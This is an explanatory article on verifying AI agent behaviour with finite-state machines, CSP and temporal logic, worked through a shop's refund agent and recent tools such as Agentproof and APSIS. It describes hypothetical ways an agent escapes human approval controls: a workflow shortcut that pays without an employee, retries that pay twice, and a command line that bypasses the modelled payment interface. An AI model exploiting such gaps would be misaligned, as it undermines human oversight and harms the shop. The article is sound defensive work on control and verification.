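# Checking AI agent behaviour with finite-state machines and communicating sequential processes

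## What is being checked: agents, events, states and processes

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions can be database queries, payments, emails or questions to a person. The order of actions often matters more than any single action. For example, a payment that is routine after a manager's approval may be fraud before it. Finite-state machines and communicating sequential processes (CSP) are two notations for describing the orders of actions that a system can produce or is allowed to produce. Both have exact mathematical meanings, so a computer can check a description of an agent against a description of the rules by searching for a sequence of actions that breaks them. Engineers have long used such methods on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers,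 and researchers now apply them to agents.

### A refund agent

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, verifies that the writer is the person who placed it, asks an employee to approve the refund, and pays. If the employee refuses, the agent tells the customer and pays nothing. The shop's most important rule is that the agent must not pay before it has verified the customer and an employee has approved a refund for that order.

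The language model inside this agent only reads and writes text, and never interacts with the payment system directly. A surrounding program, the harness, describes the available tools to the model, reads its reply, carries out any tool call the reply contains, and adds the result to the text for the next round. The agent is the model and the harness together. Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, distinguish the model from the harness in the same way, describing the model as the reasoning core and the harness as the larger system through which it acts.

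*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) formalizes this loop as an "agentic machine", which has a set of states S and two functions. The prompt function p maps the current state s to a text p(s), which goes to the language model. The model returns a completion c, and the harness function h maps s and c to the next state h(s, c), unless the machine halts or gets stuck in an endless computation. Both functions are deterministic, so any randomness comes from the language model. In the refund agent, s might hold the conversation, the order record and the employee's answer. If c is a request to pay, h determines whether the payment is made. h also parses the model's text, and it is conventional software of a kind that people already know how to verify.

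### Events, traces and states

An event is one observable step, such as a tool call, a message or an approval. In *The Theory and Practice of Concurrency*, the standard later text on CSP, Roscoe (1997) treats events as instantaneous, each happening at the moment when all its participants have agreed to it. An employee may think about a refund all afternoon, but the approval is modelled as a single instant.

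A description's alphabet is the fixed set of events it can mention. Roscoe calls the choice of alphabet "perhaps the most important modelling decision". A purchase in a shop can be one event, or it can be split into an offer, an acceptance, a payment and the return of change. A refund approval can likewise be a single event, "approve", but then the description can't show anything happening between the request and the answer. If customers can cancel while the request sits in the employee's inbox, the description needs one event for the request and another for the answer.

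A trace is the sequence of events in one run up to some moment. "Look up, verify, request approval, approve, pay" is a trace, and so are its first two events alone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, mostly covers plans, which are the action sequences that an agent commits to executing. A refund agent always has a trace, but it may never have a plan if it picks one action at a time.

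A state records whatever about the past still matters for what can happen next. A finite-state machine has finitely many states, one of them the start, and rules for which event leads from which state to which. Five states might be enough for the refund agent: nothing checked, customer verified, approval pending, approved, and paid. A labelled transition system is the same except that it can have infinitely many states. Roscoe defines it as a set of nodes with a relation between nodes for each event; usually one node is the start. Because these are relations, two arrows with the same event can lead from one node to different nodes. Modelling a payment call that sometimes succeeds and sometimes times out requires this. It is called nondeterminism: the same input can lead to different behaviour, and nobody outside the system controls which.

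A process is finite-state if a finite labelled transition system can represent it. The agentic machine above may well not be finite-state, because a state that holds the whole conversation can grow without limit. Someone therefore has to decide which differences to keep in the description and which to drop. The resulting map from what really happens to the events and states of the description is called the abstraction, and every later result depends on it.

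### Program, rule or record

A diagram of the refund agent might have only one arrow labelled "pay", starting at the state "approved". Readers can easily confuse three meanings of this diagram. It may describe the harness, meaning that the code allows a payment only from that state. It may state the shop's rule, which the harness may or may not follow. Or it may summarise the logs, meaning only that payments came after approvals in the recorded runs. Verification compares a description of the program with the rule, and a summary of the logs cannot replace either.

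Descriptions of the program are often easy to get because developers already build agents around explicit states. One example is MarkovSim, a harness for engineering simulations that passed 16 of 18 benchmark runs. The agent that drafts the simulation plan starts in a state named ANALYSIS. When it needs information or a review, it moves to ASK_HUMAN, then returns to ANALYSIS with the engineer's reply. It moves to ACCEPT only after the engineer approves the draft. A separate agent builds the simulation, going from GENERATION to VERIFICATION and, after a failed check, through REFINEMENT back to VERIFICATION. Within each state, the language model still reasons and calls tools. Lei and colleagues introduced the states mainly to manage memory, since the harness rebuilds the model's working text at the transitions, but a checker can use the same structure. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues,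 2026) automatically extracts graphs of these states and transitions from agents written in four common frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK.

State machines drawn from logs look much like those used as rules. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds them from "directly follows" relations, with an arrow wherever one kind of step came straight after another in a recorded run, and uses them to predict next steps and failures. *Taxi* (2026) diagrams how four agents move between eight kinds of behaviour. Claude and DeepSeek tend to consult a tool for known vulnerability patterns just before they conclude, while two Gemini models rarely do. The diagrams leave out every transition with a probability below 0.15, so a missing arrow means that the transition seldom happens, whereas in a rule it would mean that the transition must never happen.

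In a finer version with 29 behaviours, the next behaviour is also hard to predict from the current one. On new runs, knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, which is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely options.

### The language model as an unconstrained chooser

A language model's behaviour follows from billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as a set of rules, so verification usually leaves the model unanalysed. *AgentVerify* (2026) treats it as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite-state machine that the surrounding software defines. The model may choose any action available in each state, including a mistaken or harmful one, and the proof must hold for every choice.

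*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea most literally. It declares the language model as a procedure with no body in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, so the checker must assume that the procedure could return any value of the type "action". For the refund agent, the type might have four values: look up, verify, request approval and pay. The proof by induction shows that the rule holds at the start and that, if it has held so far, the next event also complies with it for each of the four actions. If "pay" arrives without an approval, the harness therefore has to respond with an event that has no effect. The rule then holds for every possible sequence of actions, including any that the real model produces.

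The check can ignore the network's internals because the interface alone fixes the set of actions. A retrained model picks from the same four values, and so does a model that a customer has tricked with a message. Moon and Varshney proved a result of this kind for PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework with four kinds of action. They proved that file reads stay inside a given folder, tool calls stay on an approved list, and the number of steps stays under a limit.

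*AgentVerify* also offers weak experimental evidence for not verifying the neural network itself, though the induction does not depend on it. On 15 synthetic scenarios, a verifier that judged the language model's outputs directly was right 13.33% of the time, against 86.67% for analysis of the recorded events. The task was a yes-or-no verdict, on which a coin toss would be right about half the time, so a score of 13% suggests a badly built comparison more than any limit of neural verification. Dantas and colleagues place the study in their high-risk-of-bias group.

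A proof about actions does not cover content, however. The refund agent could describe the kettle to the employee in misleading terms, get approval, and pay while still following the rule. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their method for this reason. They also assume that every outside effect passes through the modelled interface. If the refund agent had a general command line that could reach the payment service, it could pay without using the modelled "pay" action. A checker that allows every choice will also report violations that the real model might never commit, and the developer must then repair the harness or justify dismissing them.

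### Safety, liveness and model checking

The refund rule is a safety property. Lamport's test for such a property, in *Session 9 Liveness*, is that a finite portion of any run that violates it is enough to show the violation. Once "pay" appears in a trace with no earlier "approve", the trace violates the rule, and no later event can undo that.

"Every refund request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. No finite trace refutes it, because the answer might still come later. The shop needs both safety and liveness properties, because an agent that does nothing satisfies the safety property "never pay without approval" but answers no requests. Lamport makes the same point about programs that satisfy a safety property by never entering the code it protects.

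Liveness is hard to prove for an unconstrained chooser, because a component that may pick any action may also look up the same order forever and never answer a customer. Proving it requires assuming that the parts of the system keep making progress, including, for an agent, the language model. A deadline is often a practical alternative. "An answer within five days" is a safety property, because a finite trace covering the five days shows whether it holds. CSP users can express the deadline by adding an event, traditionally named "tock", that marks the passage of one unit of time.

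Model checking is the automatic search for violations. It requires a formal property, a state machine that represents the system, and a procedure that searches the state space exhaustively (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009, *Model Checking*). For a simple safety rule, the checker begins at the start state and follows every transition, recording each new state, until it finds no more. If it reaches a violation, it returns the path that led there, called a counterexample. Clarke and colleagues consider it impossible to overestimate the importance of counterexamples for debugging.

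Testing runs the real agent on chosen inputs and observes what happens. It finds only faults on the paths it happens to exercise, and with a nondeterministic system a passed test may fail on the next attempt; Roscoe calls such systems untestable in principle. With four possible actions, ten steps already allow more than a million sequences. A checker has no need to run them one by one, because sequences that end in the same state have the same future. Six states and four actions make 24 combinations to examine. (The numbers get much worse when several components run together, a problem known to specialists as state explosion.)

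Suppose the harness stores approval as a single yes or no for the whole conversation. An employee approves the kettle, and the customer then mentions a television. The agent looks up that order and pays for it using the same approval. A tester who tries only one order per conversation will never see this fault. A model checker will find it quickly, provided that the system model, the formal description of the agent and its surroundings, allows a second order. If the person who wrote the description also assumed one order per conversation, the model checker will miss the fault too.

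### From Hoare's notation to a broken protocol

The refund agent, the employee and the payment service act at their own pace and affect one another only when they communicate. CSP is a notation for describing such systems. C.A.R. Hoare introduced the name in a 1978 paper, for a programming language in which each process has its own private variables and exchanges messages with the others by handshake. CSP now normally means a second notation, which Hoare presented in his 1985 book, *Communicating Sequential Processes*. It describes only the communications of a process, not the calculations inside it. Roscoe remarks that the two notations have little in common "in all but the deepest sense".

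Roscoe, who became Hoare's research student in 1978, helped to develop the mathematical theory, and much of it was in place by the early 1980s. For years afterwards people reasoned in CSP by hand, which limited them to small, elegant examples. The checker FDR (Failures/Divergences Refinement) changed that. According to the University of Oxford's *FDR* page, the tool can verify freedom from deadlock (nothing further can happen) and livelock (endless internal activity with no outward result), along with general safety and liveness properties. FDR takes two CSP processes, a specification and an implementation, and tests whether the implementation refines the specification. In the simplest case, this means that every trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification.

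*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) used such a tool to find a flaw in a protocol that lets two parties, A and B, confirm each other's identity. A sends B a fresh random number, encrypted so that only B can read it. B returns it with a random number of its own, encrypted for A, and A sends B's number back. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years, and someone had published a mistaken proof of the protocol's correctness.

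Lowe described A and B as CSP processes and added the most general intruder, a process that can, in any order, intercept any message, read those encrypted for it, and replay or forge others from what it has learned. This intruder is the unconstrained chooser, modelled three decades before language-model agents. The rule was that B may commit to a session with A only if A has started one with B. It has the same form as "pay only after approve".

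FDR returned a counterexample. A opens an honest session with the intruder, who passes A's number on to B under A's name. B encrypts its reply for A, so the intruder cannot read it and instead forwards it to A as its own reply. A decrypts it and sends B's number back to the intruder, who can then use the number to convince B that it is A.

Lowe repaired the protocol by putting B's name inside the second message. FDR then found no attack, but it checked only a system with one A and one B, each running the protocol once. Lowe proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on this small one.

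## Turning a policy into events, states and rules

Before a model checker can use an online shop's refund policy, someone has to turn a few paragraphs of English into a finite list of events and an exact rule about their order. That person has to choose the events, decide how finely to split them and which data to keep, and match them to entries in the harness's log. If any of these choices is wrong, the check can pass even though the agent breaks the policy.

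### Choosing events and data

Tool calls are the easiest events to record, because the harness carries them all out. *AgentVerify* records events by wrapping the harness functions that dispatch actions and access memory, without changing the language model.

Approvals are harder, because people often give them in ordinary chat. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, worked with customer service agents that must get the user's explicit consent for some actions. They added a tool named "action_confirmed" that only records the user's approval in the trace. But the language model calls this tool, so the event records the model's belief that the user agreed. If the model takes "I'll think about it" as a yes, the trace contains an approval that nobody gave. A button that only the employee can press produces a more trustworthy event.

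The log also separates attempts from results. A call to the verification tool may return "user not found", and a mapping that turns every such call into the event "verify" would count failures as successes. Kamath and colleagues therefore store in each event the tool's name, its arguments, its output, and selected facts about the shop's records just before the call. One of their rules lets the agent look up an order only if it has already called a tool that finds a user by email, that call succeeded, and the user it found owns the order. A payment call that timed out, however, may still have moved the money, so the cautious choice for payments is to count the attempt itself as "pay".

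Leaving out data can hide violations. Suppose an employee approves a refund of €40 for the kettle and the agent pays €400. If the only events are "verify", "approve" and "pay", the trace looks correct. To catch the error, the harness can compare the two amounts and record only whether they match. Putting the amounts into the events would require a much larger machine, with a separate "approved" state for each of the 100,000 possible amounts up to €1,000, counted in cents. Kamath and colleagues use such a comparison for payment methods, with a function that looks up the order and returns true if the refund goes back to the original method. The comparison happens outside the model, so the check is reliable only if the comparison is correct.

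The number of states grows quickly even when every fact is either true or false. In *LogicGuard*, Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) describe the situation of an agent in the game Minecraft, or in a simulated household, by n such facts, for example whether the agent has a wooden pickaxe. This gives up to 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten facts and more than a million for twenty. They chose the Minecraft facts by hand. For the household tasks, a program starts with the facts that the goals and safety rules mention, then adds others that changed during exploratory runs. Starting from the rules also makes sense for a refund policy, because a distinction that no rule depends on only adds states.

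*AgentVerify* describes the same trade-off. If the states are too fine, their number explodes, and if they are too coarse, they cannot express the safety property. The paper arranges events in three levels: category (such as memory or tool), operation (such as read or write) and specific resource. A search over five trial scenarios determined how much detail to keep, but people still had to write the mapping from log to states, which the paper lists as a limitation.

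In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) recommend wording each fact as a single condition in positive form. The language models they tested often invented one fact for "connection successful" and another for "connection unsuccessful". The logic then allows both to be true at once. A refund model with independent facts "approved" and "refused" has the same problem.

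### Why the model should allow too much

A simplified model can omit some of the real system's behaviour or include behaviour it doesn't have. For a safety check, only the omissions are dangerous.

A check is sound if finding no violating trace in the model means that the real agent has none either. Two conditions together guarantee this. First, every trace of the real agent, once translated into the model's events, must also be a trace of the model. Second, every real violation of the policy must translate into a violation of the formal rule. Any real violation would then appear in the model as a violating trace.

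The €400 refund breaks the second condition because a real violation becomes a harmless trace. An overlooked retry function breaks the first condition because, if the harness repeats a payment call after a timeout, the real system can pay twice on one approval, while a model without retries contains only one payment.

A model that allows behaviour the agent cannot produce can cause false alarms. Xavier and colleagues prove the soundness of a check that follows every path through an agent's workflow graph, including paths that its branch conditions rule out. They did not measure how many of the reported violations are impossible in practice. A developer who finds a false alarm can add the missing condition to the model and check again.

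Extra behaviour in a model is harmful when we check whether the agent can do something. If the model allows more than the agent can do, it cannot show that the agent can complete a refund, because the path to completion may exist only in the model.

### The refund rule as an automaton

Suppose the shop's policy is that each payment needs its own approval, given after the customer is verified. A machine with four states and three events, "verify", "approve" and "pay", can express this policy. The table shows which state each event leads to.

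| Current state | verify | approve | pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| U: customer unverified | V | U | X |
| V: verified, no unused approval | V | A | X |
| A: verified, one unused approval | A | A | V |
| X: rule violated | X | X | X |

The machine describes the rule, not the harness, so it has a transition for every event in every state, including events the harness would never allow.

On the trace verify, approve, pay, pay, the machine starts in U and moves to V, A, V and X. The first payment uses up the approval, so the second is a violation. On the trace approve, verify, pay, the machine stays in U, then moves to V and X. The approval does not count because it came before verification.

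The English policy doesn't specify what happens if an employee approves twice before the agent pays. In the table, the machine stays in A, so the second approval is lost. A shop may prefer to let approvals accumulate. If it allows up to k unused approvals, the machine needs k + 3 states: U, X and one verified state for each number of unused approvals from 0 to k. With k = 1, these are the four states above.

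With no limit on k, no finite-state machine can enforce the rule. Suppose one trace has "verify" followed by i approvals, and another has "verify" followed by j approvals, where i is smaller than j. If j payments are then added to each trace, only the second is still permitted, so the machine must have been in different states before the payments began. This holds for every such pair of numbers, so the machine needs infinitely many states. An ordinary program can enforce the unlimited rule with a counter, but a checker that visits every state one by one will never finish.

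A count of approvals also doesn't show which order each one is for. If an employee approves refunds for the kettle and the television, and the agent then refunds the kettle twice, a machine that only counts approvals accepts the trace. To catch this, the machine has to record whether each order has an unused approval. For n orders this takes 2ⁿ + 2 states, so ten orders need 1,026 states, whereas counting up to ten approvals needs 13.

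### Writing rules in temporal logic

Drawing a machine for every rule is slow, and a long table is hard to read, so engineers often write rules as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) and let software build the machines. Amir Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977 for reasoning about programs.

LTL adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→). G p means that p holds now and at every later position in the trace, and F p means that p holds now or at some later position. X p means that p holds at the next position. The formula p U q means that q holds at some point and p holds at every position until then. Its weaker form, p W q, is also true if p holds throughout and q never does. The weak form suits permissions because a rule such as "no payment until an approval" should not require an approval to happen.

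Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, but most agent runs end. Dantas and colleagues therefore define the safety of a plan with LTL on finite traces (LTLf), in which F p means that p happens before the trace ends. X p is false at the last event, whatever p is, because there is no next position. A weak version, written N p here, means "p holds at the next position, if there is one".

Kamath and colleagues treat an unfinished trace as compliant as long as some continuation of it would satisfy the rule. An agent therefore breaks a rule requiring it to answer a customer request only when the run ends without an answer.

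Most practical rules follow a few patterns, which Matthew Dwyer and colleagues began to collect in the 1990s. Three of these patterns cover much of a refund policy.

| Pattern | Example | Formula | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | The agent never deletes an order | G ¬delete | 2 |
| Before | No payment until an approval | ¬pay W approve | 3 |
| Response within k steps | An answer comes within k events of each request | G(request → F≤k answer) | k + 2 |

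The k + 2 states for a response are one where nothing is pending, one for each number of steps left, and one for a violation. *AgentVerify* provides 23 templates of this sort, including one that requires approval before a high-risk tool call and one that forbids sending an email after deleting something.

A program can turn such a formula into a machine by working out, after each event, what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For ¬pay W approve there are three possible results, which become the machine's three states. After "approve" nothing remains to be satisfied, after "pay" the rule has failed, and after any other event the same formula remains. For a longer formula, the program repeats this step for every event and every new result, merging equivalent results, until no new ones appear.

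The refund rule takes two formulas. The first covers the first payment:

¬pay W (verify ∧ (¬pay W approve))

It requires that no payment happen until a verification, and that none happen after this verification until an approval. The second covers every later payment:

G(pay → N(¬pay W approve))

After each payment, a new approval is required before the next one. Applying the procedure to both formulas together produces the machine in the table. State U is the pair of formulas as written. After "verify", ¬pay W approve and the second formula remain, which is state V. After "approve", only the second formula remains, which is state A. A payment in A restores the requirement for an approval and so leads to V. Every LTLf formula produces a finite machine in this way, so no formula can express the version with unlimited stored approvals.

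### Rules that do not mean what the author meant

A checker compares a system with a formula, and it can't detect that the formula differs from the policy. One published rule for agents shows how easily this happens. Xavier and colleagues list a policy named "Deploy approval", based on an auditing standard for changes to software, and print it as:

tool:deploy -> F tool:approve

In their notation, this formula means that whenever the agent deploys software, an approval must follow. An agent that deploys first and gets approval afterwards satisfies the formula, even though approval should come first. An agent that correctly gets approval, deploys once and then stops violates it under LTLf, because no approval comes after the deployment.

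The machine their tool builds from this formula behaves differently again. It moves to a waiting state after a deployment and reports a violation only if a second deployment comes before an approval, so it does not report an agent that deploys once without approval.

This is partly because the language has no operators for the past and its "until" accepts only simple events, so a developer can't directly write "no deployment until an approval". One workaround would be to tag every event except deployments and require that tag until the approval. Xavier and colleagues have a separate check for graph paths that reach a sensitive tool without passing through a human, and it gets the order right. They also report that none of their 15 example policies needed past-time operators, but that depends on whether their formulas express the policies correctly. Their rule for personal data has a similar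 gap. It requires anonymization within three steps of fetching the data, so an agent could follow the rule and still email the data to a stranger before anonymizing it.

Rules that are correct alone can also combine into a policy that is too strict in some cases and too loose in others. Kamath and colleagues warn about this for their own "before" rules. A shop might try to express the refund policy as "before any payment there must have been an approval" and "before any approval there must have been a verification". Together these rules forbid the sequence approve, verify, approve, pay, even though the customer was verified and then approved before the payment. They also permit verify, approve, pay, pay, because a single approval satisfies the condition for both payments.

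Translating a policy into a formula can also lose details. Another retail policy in the same study allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The printed formula accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The payment tool may make these checks itself.

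Writing "if" instead of "only if" is a particularly common mistake. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a requirement that operators may override a system manually except under two conditions. GPT-5 mini translated it as "whenever the mode is selected and neither condition holds, manual override is permitted next". When one of the conditions does hold, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whether or not an override is permitted next. The formula therefore never forbids an override. In the refund example, the same mistake would be to write "if an employee has approved, the agent may pay", which does not rule out paying without approval.

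### How often language models translate correctly

Language models can now write these formulas from English, but their accuracy depends heavily on the text they translate. The highest recent scores on real requirements come from Newcomb and Ochoa, who gave six models 15 requirements from software documents, with five attempts at each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 81%, and GPT-5 mini, the weakest, 63%.

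Invalid syntax occurred only twice, whereas 32 formulas left out part of the requirement and 23 could be true when the requirement was violated. How hard a requirement looked was a poor guide to how well the models would do. All the models always succeeded on a requirement rated hard, about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens, because its wording follows the logic closely. They succeeded only 17% of the time on the short requirement about manual override. Agent policies are full of permissions and exceptions like that one, so an average over all 15 requirements may overstate how well the models would handle agent policies.

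Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They turned 1,475 random formulas into English, had each model translate the English back into a formula, and used software to check whether the result was logically equivalent to the original. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 68% to 69% and GPT-5.5 on 63% to 67%, depending on whether the prompt included examples. Success rates fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English mattered much less. The test is harsh because random formulas are more complicated than most company policies. But Opus 4.7's success rate fell to 48% when the English described a robot moving between coloured regions instead of abstract placeholders.

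The English in such benchmarks is unreliable. Bayat and colleagues inspected the sentences that no model had translated correctly and found that the English was at fault in some cases. They ended up rewriting 29% of all their paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

Software can guarantee that a formula is grammatical, but this helps much less with getting its meaning right. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small models with grammar constraints and relevant examples. This raised the share of valid formulas from Mistral-7B from 10% to 93%, but only about 40% had the right meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 94% of the formulas from its own specialised system were valid and 28% were correct. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) avoids free text. A small classifier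 answers fixed questions, such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. This method matched or beat the best language models that can run locally, using far less computation. Its formulas are always valid but can still be wrong, and its question-based version cannot produce a rule whose pattern its designers left out.

Descriptions of planning problems show the same gap. Dantas and colleagues cite an older benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of translations into PDDL, the standard language for such problems, had the right meaning. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) had a model repair its output until a planner could solve the problem and a second model call detected no errors. The accepted versions still often differed from the reference versions, including in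 runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Some of these differences may be harmless, because for many domains the comparison checked structure rather than meaning.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail agent's rules from the English policy. Agents under these rules complied with the policy in every run and completed 42.11% of tasks, the same as under the handwritten rules. This is encouraging, but the test covered only ordinary customer requests and one small agent model, so the two sets of rules could still differ on a request from a fraudster.

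Newer models will probably score higher. But for a shop with a few dozen rules, the average score matters less than whether its own rules are right, and it has time to test each one.

### Testing a rule before relying on it

One simple test is to turn the formula back into English. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed grammatical templates and ask the user to confirm the result before anything runs. Fixed templates are safer than a language model, which might repeat its original error. They would translate the deployment rule as "whenever the agent deploys, an approval happens at some later time", and most readers would notice that the approval should come first.

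Example traces are more precise. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies each requirement in its benchmark with traces that should satisfy it and traces that should not, so that a program can test a translation without a human reader. For the refund rule, these traces should pass:

- verify, approve, pay
- verify, approve, pay, approve, pay
- approve, verify, approve, pay

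And these should fail:

- pay
- verify, pay
- approve, verify, pay
- verify, approve, pay, pay

People who know the policy but not formal logic can list the traces that should pass and those that should fail, ideally before they see the formula. The traces that should fail are more valuable, because a formula that is always true accepts every trace that should pass.

A correct rule can also hold only because the event it restricts never occurs. This happens if the rule mentions "pay" but the log calls the event "issue_refund". *AgentVerify* screens for formulas that are true because of their form, but this misses wrong event names, which don't change the form. The remedy is to have the checker search for a trace in which a payment happens. If it finds none, either the agent can't pay or the model is wrong.

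The remaining test is to introduce errors on purpose. A developer can delete the approval step from the system model and run the check again. If the check still passes, it was not testing for approval. The developer can also alter the rule and see whether the example traces expose the change.

| Change to the refund rule | Example trace that exposes it |
|---|---|
| An approval remains valid after the payment | verify, approve, pay, pay now passes |
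| An approval before verification counts | approve, verify, pay now passes |
| An approval before verification is a violation | approve, verify, approve, pay now fails |
| The machine can store two approvals | none |

The last change goes unnoticed because no listed trace has two approvals in a row after verification. The missing trace is verify, approve, approve, pay, pay, and the shop has to decide whether it should pass. An employee who double-clicks the approval button would produce its first three events.

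## Checking a fixed workflow before deployment

Once the refund rule is written as a small finite-state machine, a program can compare it with the agent. This is easiest when the developer has laid out the agent's steps in advance as a graph. In LangGraph, a widely used framework for this, the developer adds each step as a node and each permitted move as an edge. The language model still writes text and chooses among branches, but it can't add new ones.

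Suppose the shop builds its refund agent from eight nodes:

| Node | What happens there | Possible next nodes |
|---|---|---|
| start | A request arrives | classify |
| classify | The language model sorts the request | verify, pay |
| verify | The harness confirms the customer's identity | ask |
| ask | An employee reads the request and decides | approve, refuse |
| approve | The harness records the approval | pay |
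| refuse | The agent tells the customer | end |
| pay | The agent pays the refund | end |
| end | The run finishes | none |

A developer added the edge from "classify" to "pay" as a shortcut for refunds under €10. The shop's policy contains no such exception.

### Dead ends, traps and missing people

A program can find some faults from the shape of the graph alone. It marks every node it can reach from "start". If "end" remains unmarked, no run can finish. A node other than "end" with no outgoing edge is a dead end, where a run stops before finishing. Xavier and colleagues give the example of an email agent whose developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority mail but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The agent still handles urgent mail, so a tester who tries only urgent mail won't notice the fault.

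A loop with no way out is harder to spot, because every node in it has an outgoing edge. The program finds it with a second search that starts at "end" and follows the edges backwards. Any node that only the forward search reaches has no path to "end". *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a research agent in which the step "analyze" led to "verify" and "verify" always led back to "analyze". One run cost $47,000 when it should have cost less than $50. LangGraph compiles the faulty graph without an error. The backward search shows only that a way out exists. If leaving the loop depends on the language model's output, the loop may never end, so the developer still has to limit the number of rounds.

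Business process researchers have long checked a similar property called soundness. A process is sound if every case can finish, any case that finishes does so properly, and every task can happen in some case.

A good test of human oversight deletes the human nodes and searches the graph again from "start". In the refund graph, the search still reaches "pay" through the shortcut after "ask" is deleted, so the agent can pay without involving a human. A test that only looks for a human node would miss this, because the graph contains "ask".

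### Searching the graph and the rule together

Even the better test misses some violations. Suppose the developer removes the shortcut but adds an edge from "pay" back to itself so that the harness retries after a timeout. Every path to a payment now passes through an employee, but the agent can pay twice on one approval. The checker must track the rule's state as it moves through the graph to catch this.

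It does so by searching pairs, each made of a graph node and a state of the refund machine: U (customer unverified), V (verified, no unused approval), A (one unused approval) or X (rule violated). With eight nodes and four states there are at most 32 pairs. If the graph has an edge from node v to node u, the pair (v, q) leads to

(u, δ(q, σ(u)))

where σ(u) is the event that happens at u, and δ gives the rule's next state after that event. Nodes such as "classify" and "ask" produce no event that the rule mentions, so they leave q unchanged.

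For the original graph, the search starts at (start, U) and moves to (classify, U). From there, one edge leads to (verify, V). The other leads to (pay, X), because a payment in state U breaks the rule. The checker stops after finding only four pairs and returns the counterexample start, classify, pay. If it explores pairs in the order it finds them, its first counterexample is a shortest one.

The counterexample doesn't settle whether the workflow or the policy should change. If the shop wants to keep the shortcut, it has to rewrite the rule to permit small refunds without approval. If it removes the shortcut, the search runs to the end:

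| Pair | Pairs that follow |
|---|---|
| (start, U) | (classify, U) |
| (classify, U) | (verify, V) |
| (verify, V) | (ask, V) |
| (ask, V) | (approve, A), (refuse, V) |
| (approve, A) | (pay, V) |
| (refuse, V) | (end, V) |
| (pay, V) | (end, V), already found |
| (end, V) | none |

The search reaches eight of the 32 pairs, and none of the eight contains X. So no run of this graph can break the rule, whatever the language model chooses. The search reaches the starting pair and every pair one step after a pair it has reached, so by induction it reaches every pair that a run can reach.

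With the retry edge, (pay, V) also leads to (pay, X), and the counterexample ends in two payments. A search over nodes alone would ignore this edge because it has already visited "pay".

If a rule requires a later step, such as sending a receipt after each payment, the checker must also count as a violation any run that reaches "end" with a receipt still unsent.

### Agentproof and its 18 workflows

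Xavier and colleagues built this method into Agentproof, released in March 2026. It extracts the graph from a workflow in one of four supported frameworks, then runs six structural checks. Four look for unreachable exits, traps, dead ends and the absence of any human step. The other two check that branching nodes have properly labelled edges and that each tool step has a named tool. The stronger test for paths that avoid a human is optional. For each temporal rule, Agentproof then searches the pairs. Automatic extraction saves work, since translating one eight-node email workflow by hand for SPIN, an established model checker, took about 60 lines.

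Xavier and colleagues tested the checks on 18 workflows they wrote themselves. They deliberately put structural defects in five of them: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no run could reach, one had wrongly labelled branches, and one had a tool step with no declared tool. Finding these defects shows that the checks work on known faults, but not how common such faults are.

Ten of the 18 workflows had no human step, but whether that is a defect depends on the task. The team reports 75% precision for this check, with one false positive, excluding cases it considers arguable. That implies only three clear violations and about six arguable ones.

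Xavier and colleagues also tested their 15 temporal rules on 180 random runs, ten for each workflow. The pair search found the same violations of the "forbidden tool" and "must be followed by" rules as these runs, plus one they missed, in which no human review followed an email draft. It is unclear how the search found this violation. The machine printed in the paper for such rules has the flaw described earlier for the deployment rule, so it should report a missing review only after the agent drafts a second email.

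The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. That time excludes the pair search, which the team ran only on its own workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, exploring at most 24 pairs. Speed is still unlikely to be a problem for a single fixed workflow, because the number of pairs for a given rule grows only in proportion to the number of nodes.

### Faults in real workflows

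Chen and colleagues offer much better evidence about the faults developers actually make. They collected 861 bug reports from 13 frameworks and classed 783 as faults in the workflow itself. Only about a quarter of those were visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depended on what the steps do. For example, two fraud checks might run in parallel and write their results to the same field. If "clear" overwrites "suspicious", the payment goes through even though the graph looks correct.

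Their tool, APSIS, therefore records more than nodes and edges, such as which inputs a step requires and how the framework merges simultaneous writes. They tested it on 135 faulty workflows, each paired with its repaired version:

| Method | Share of faulty workflows reported | Share of repaired workflows wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |
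| GPT-5.5 as judge | 80% | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 as judge | 77% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4 as judge | 88% | 67% |

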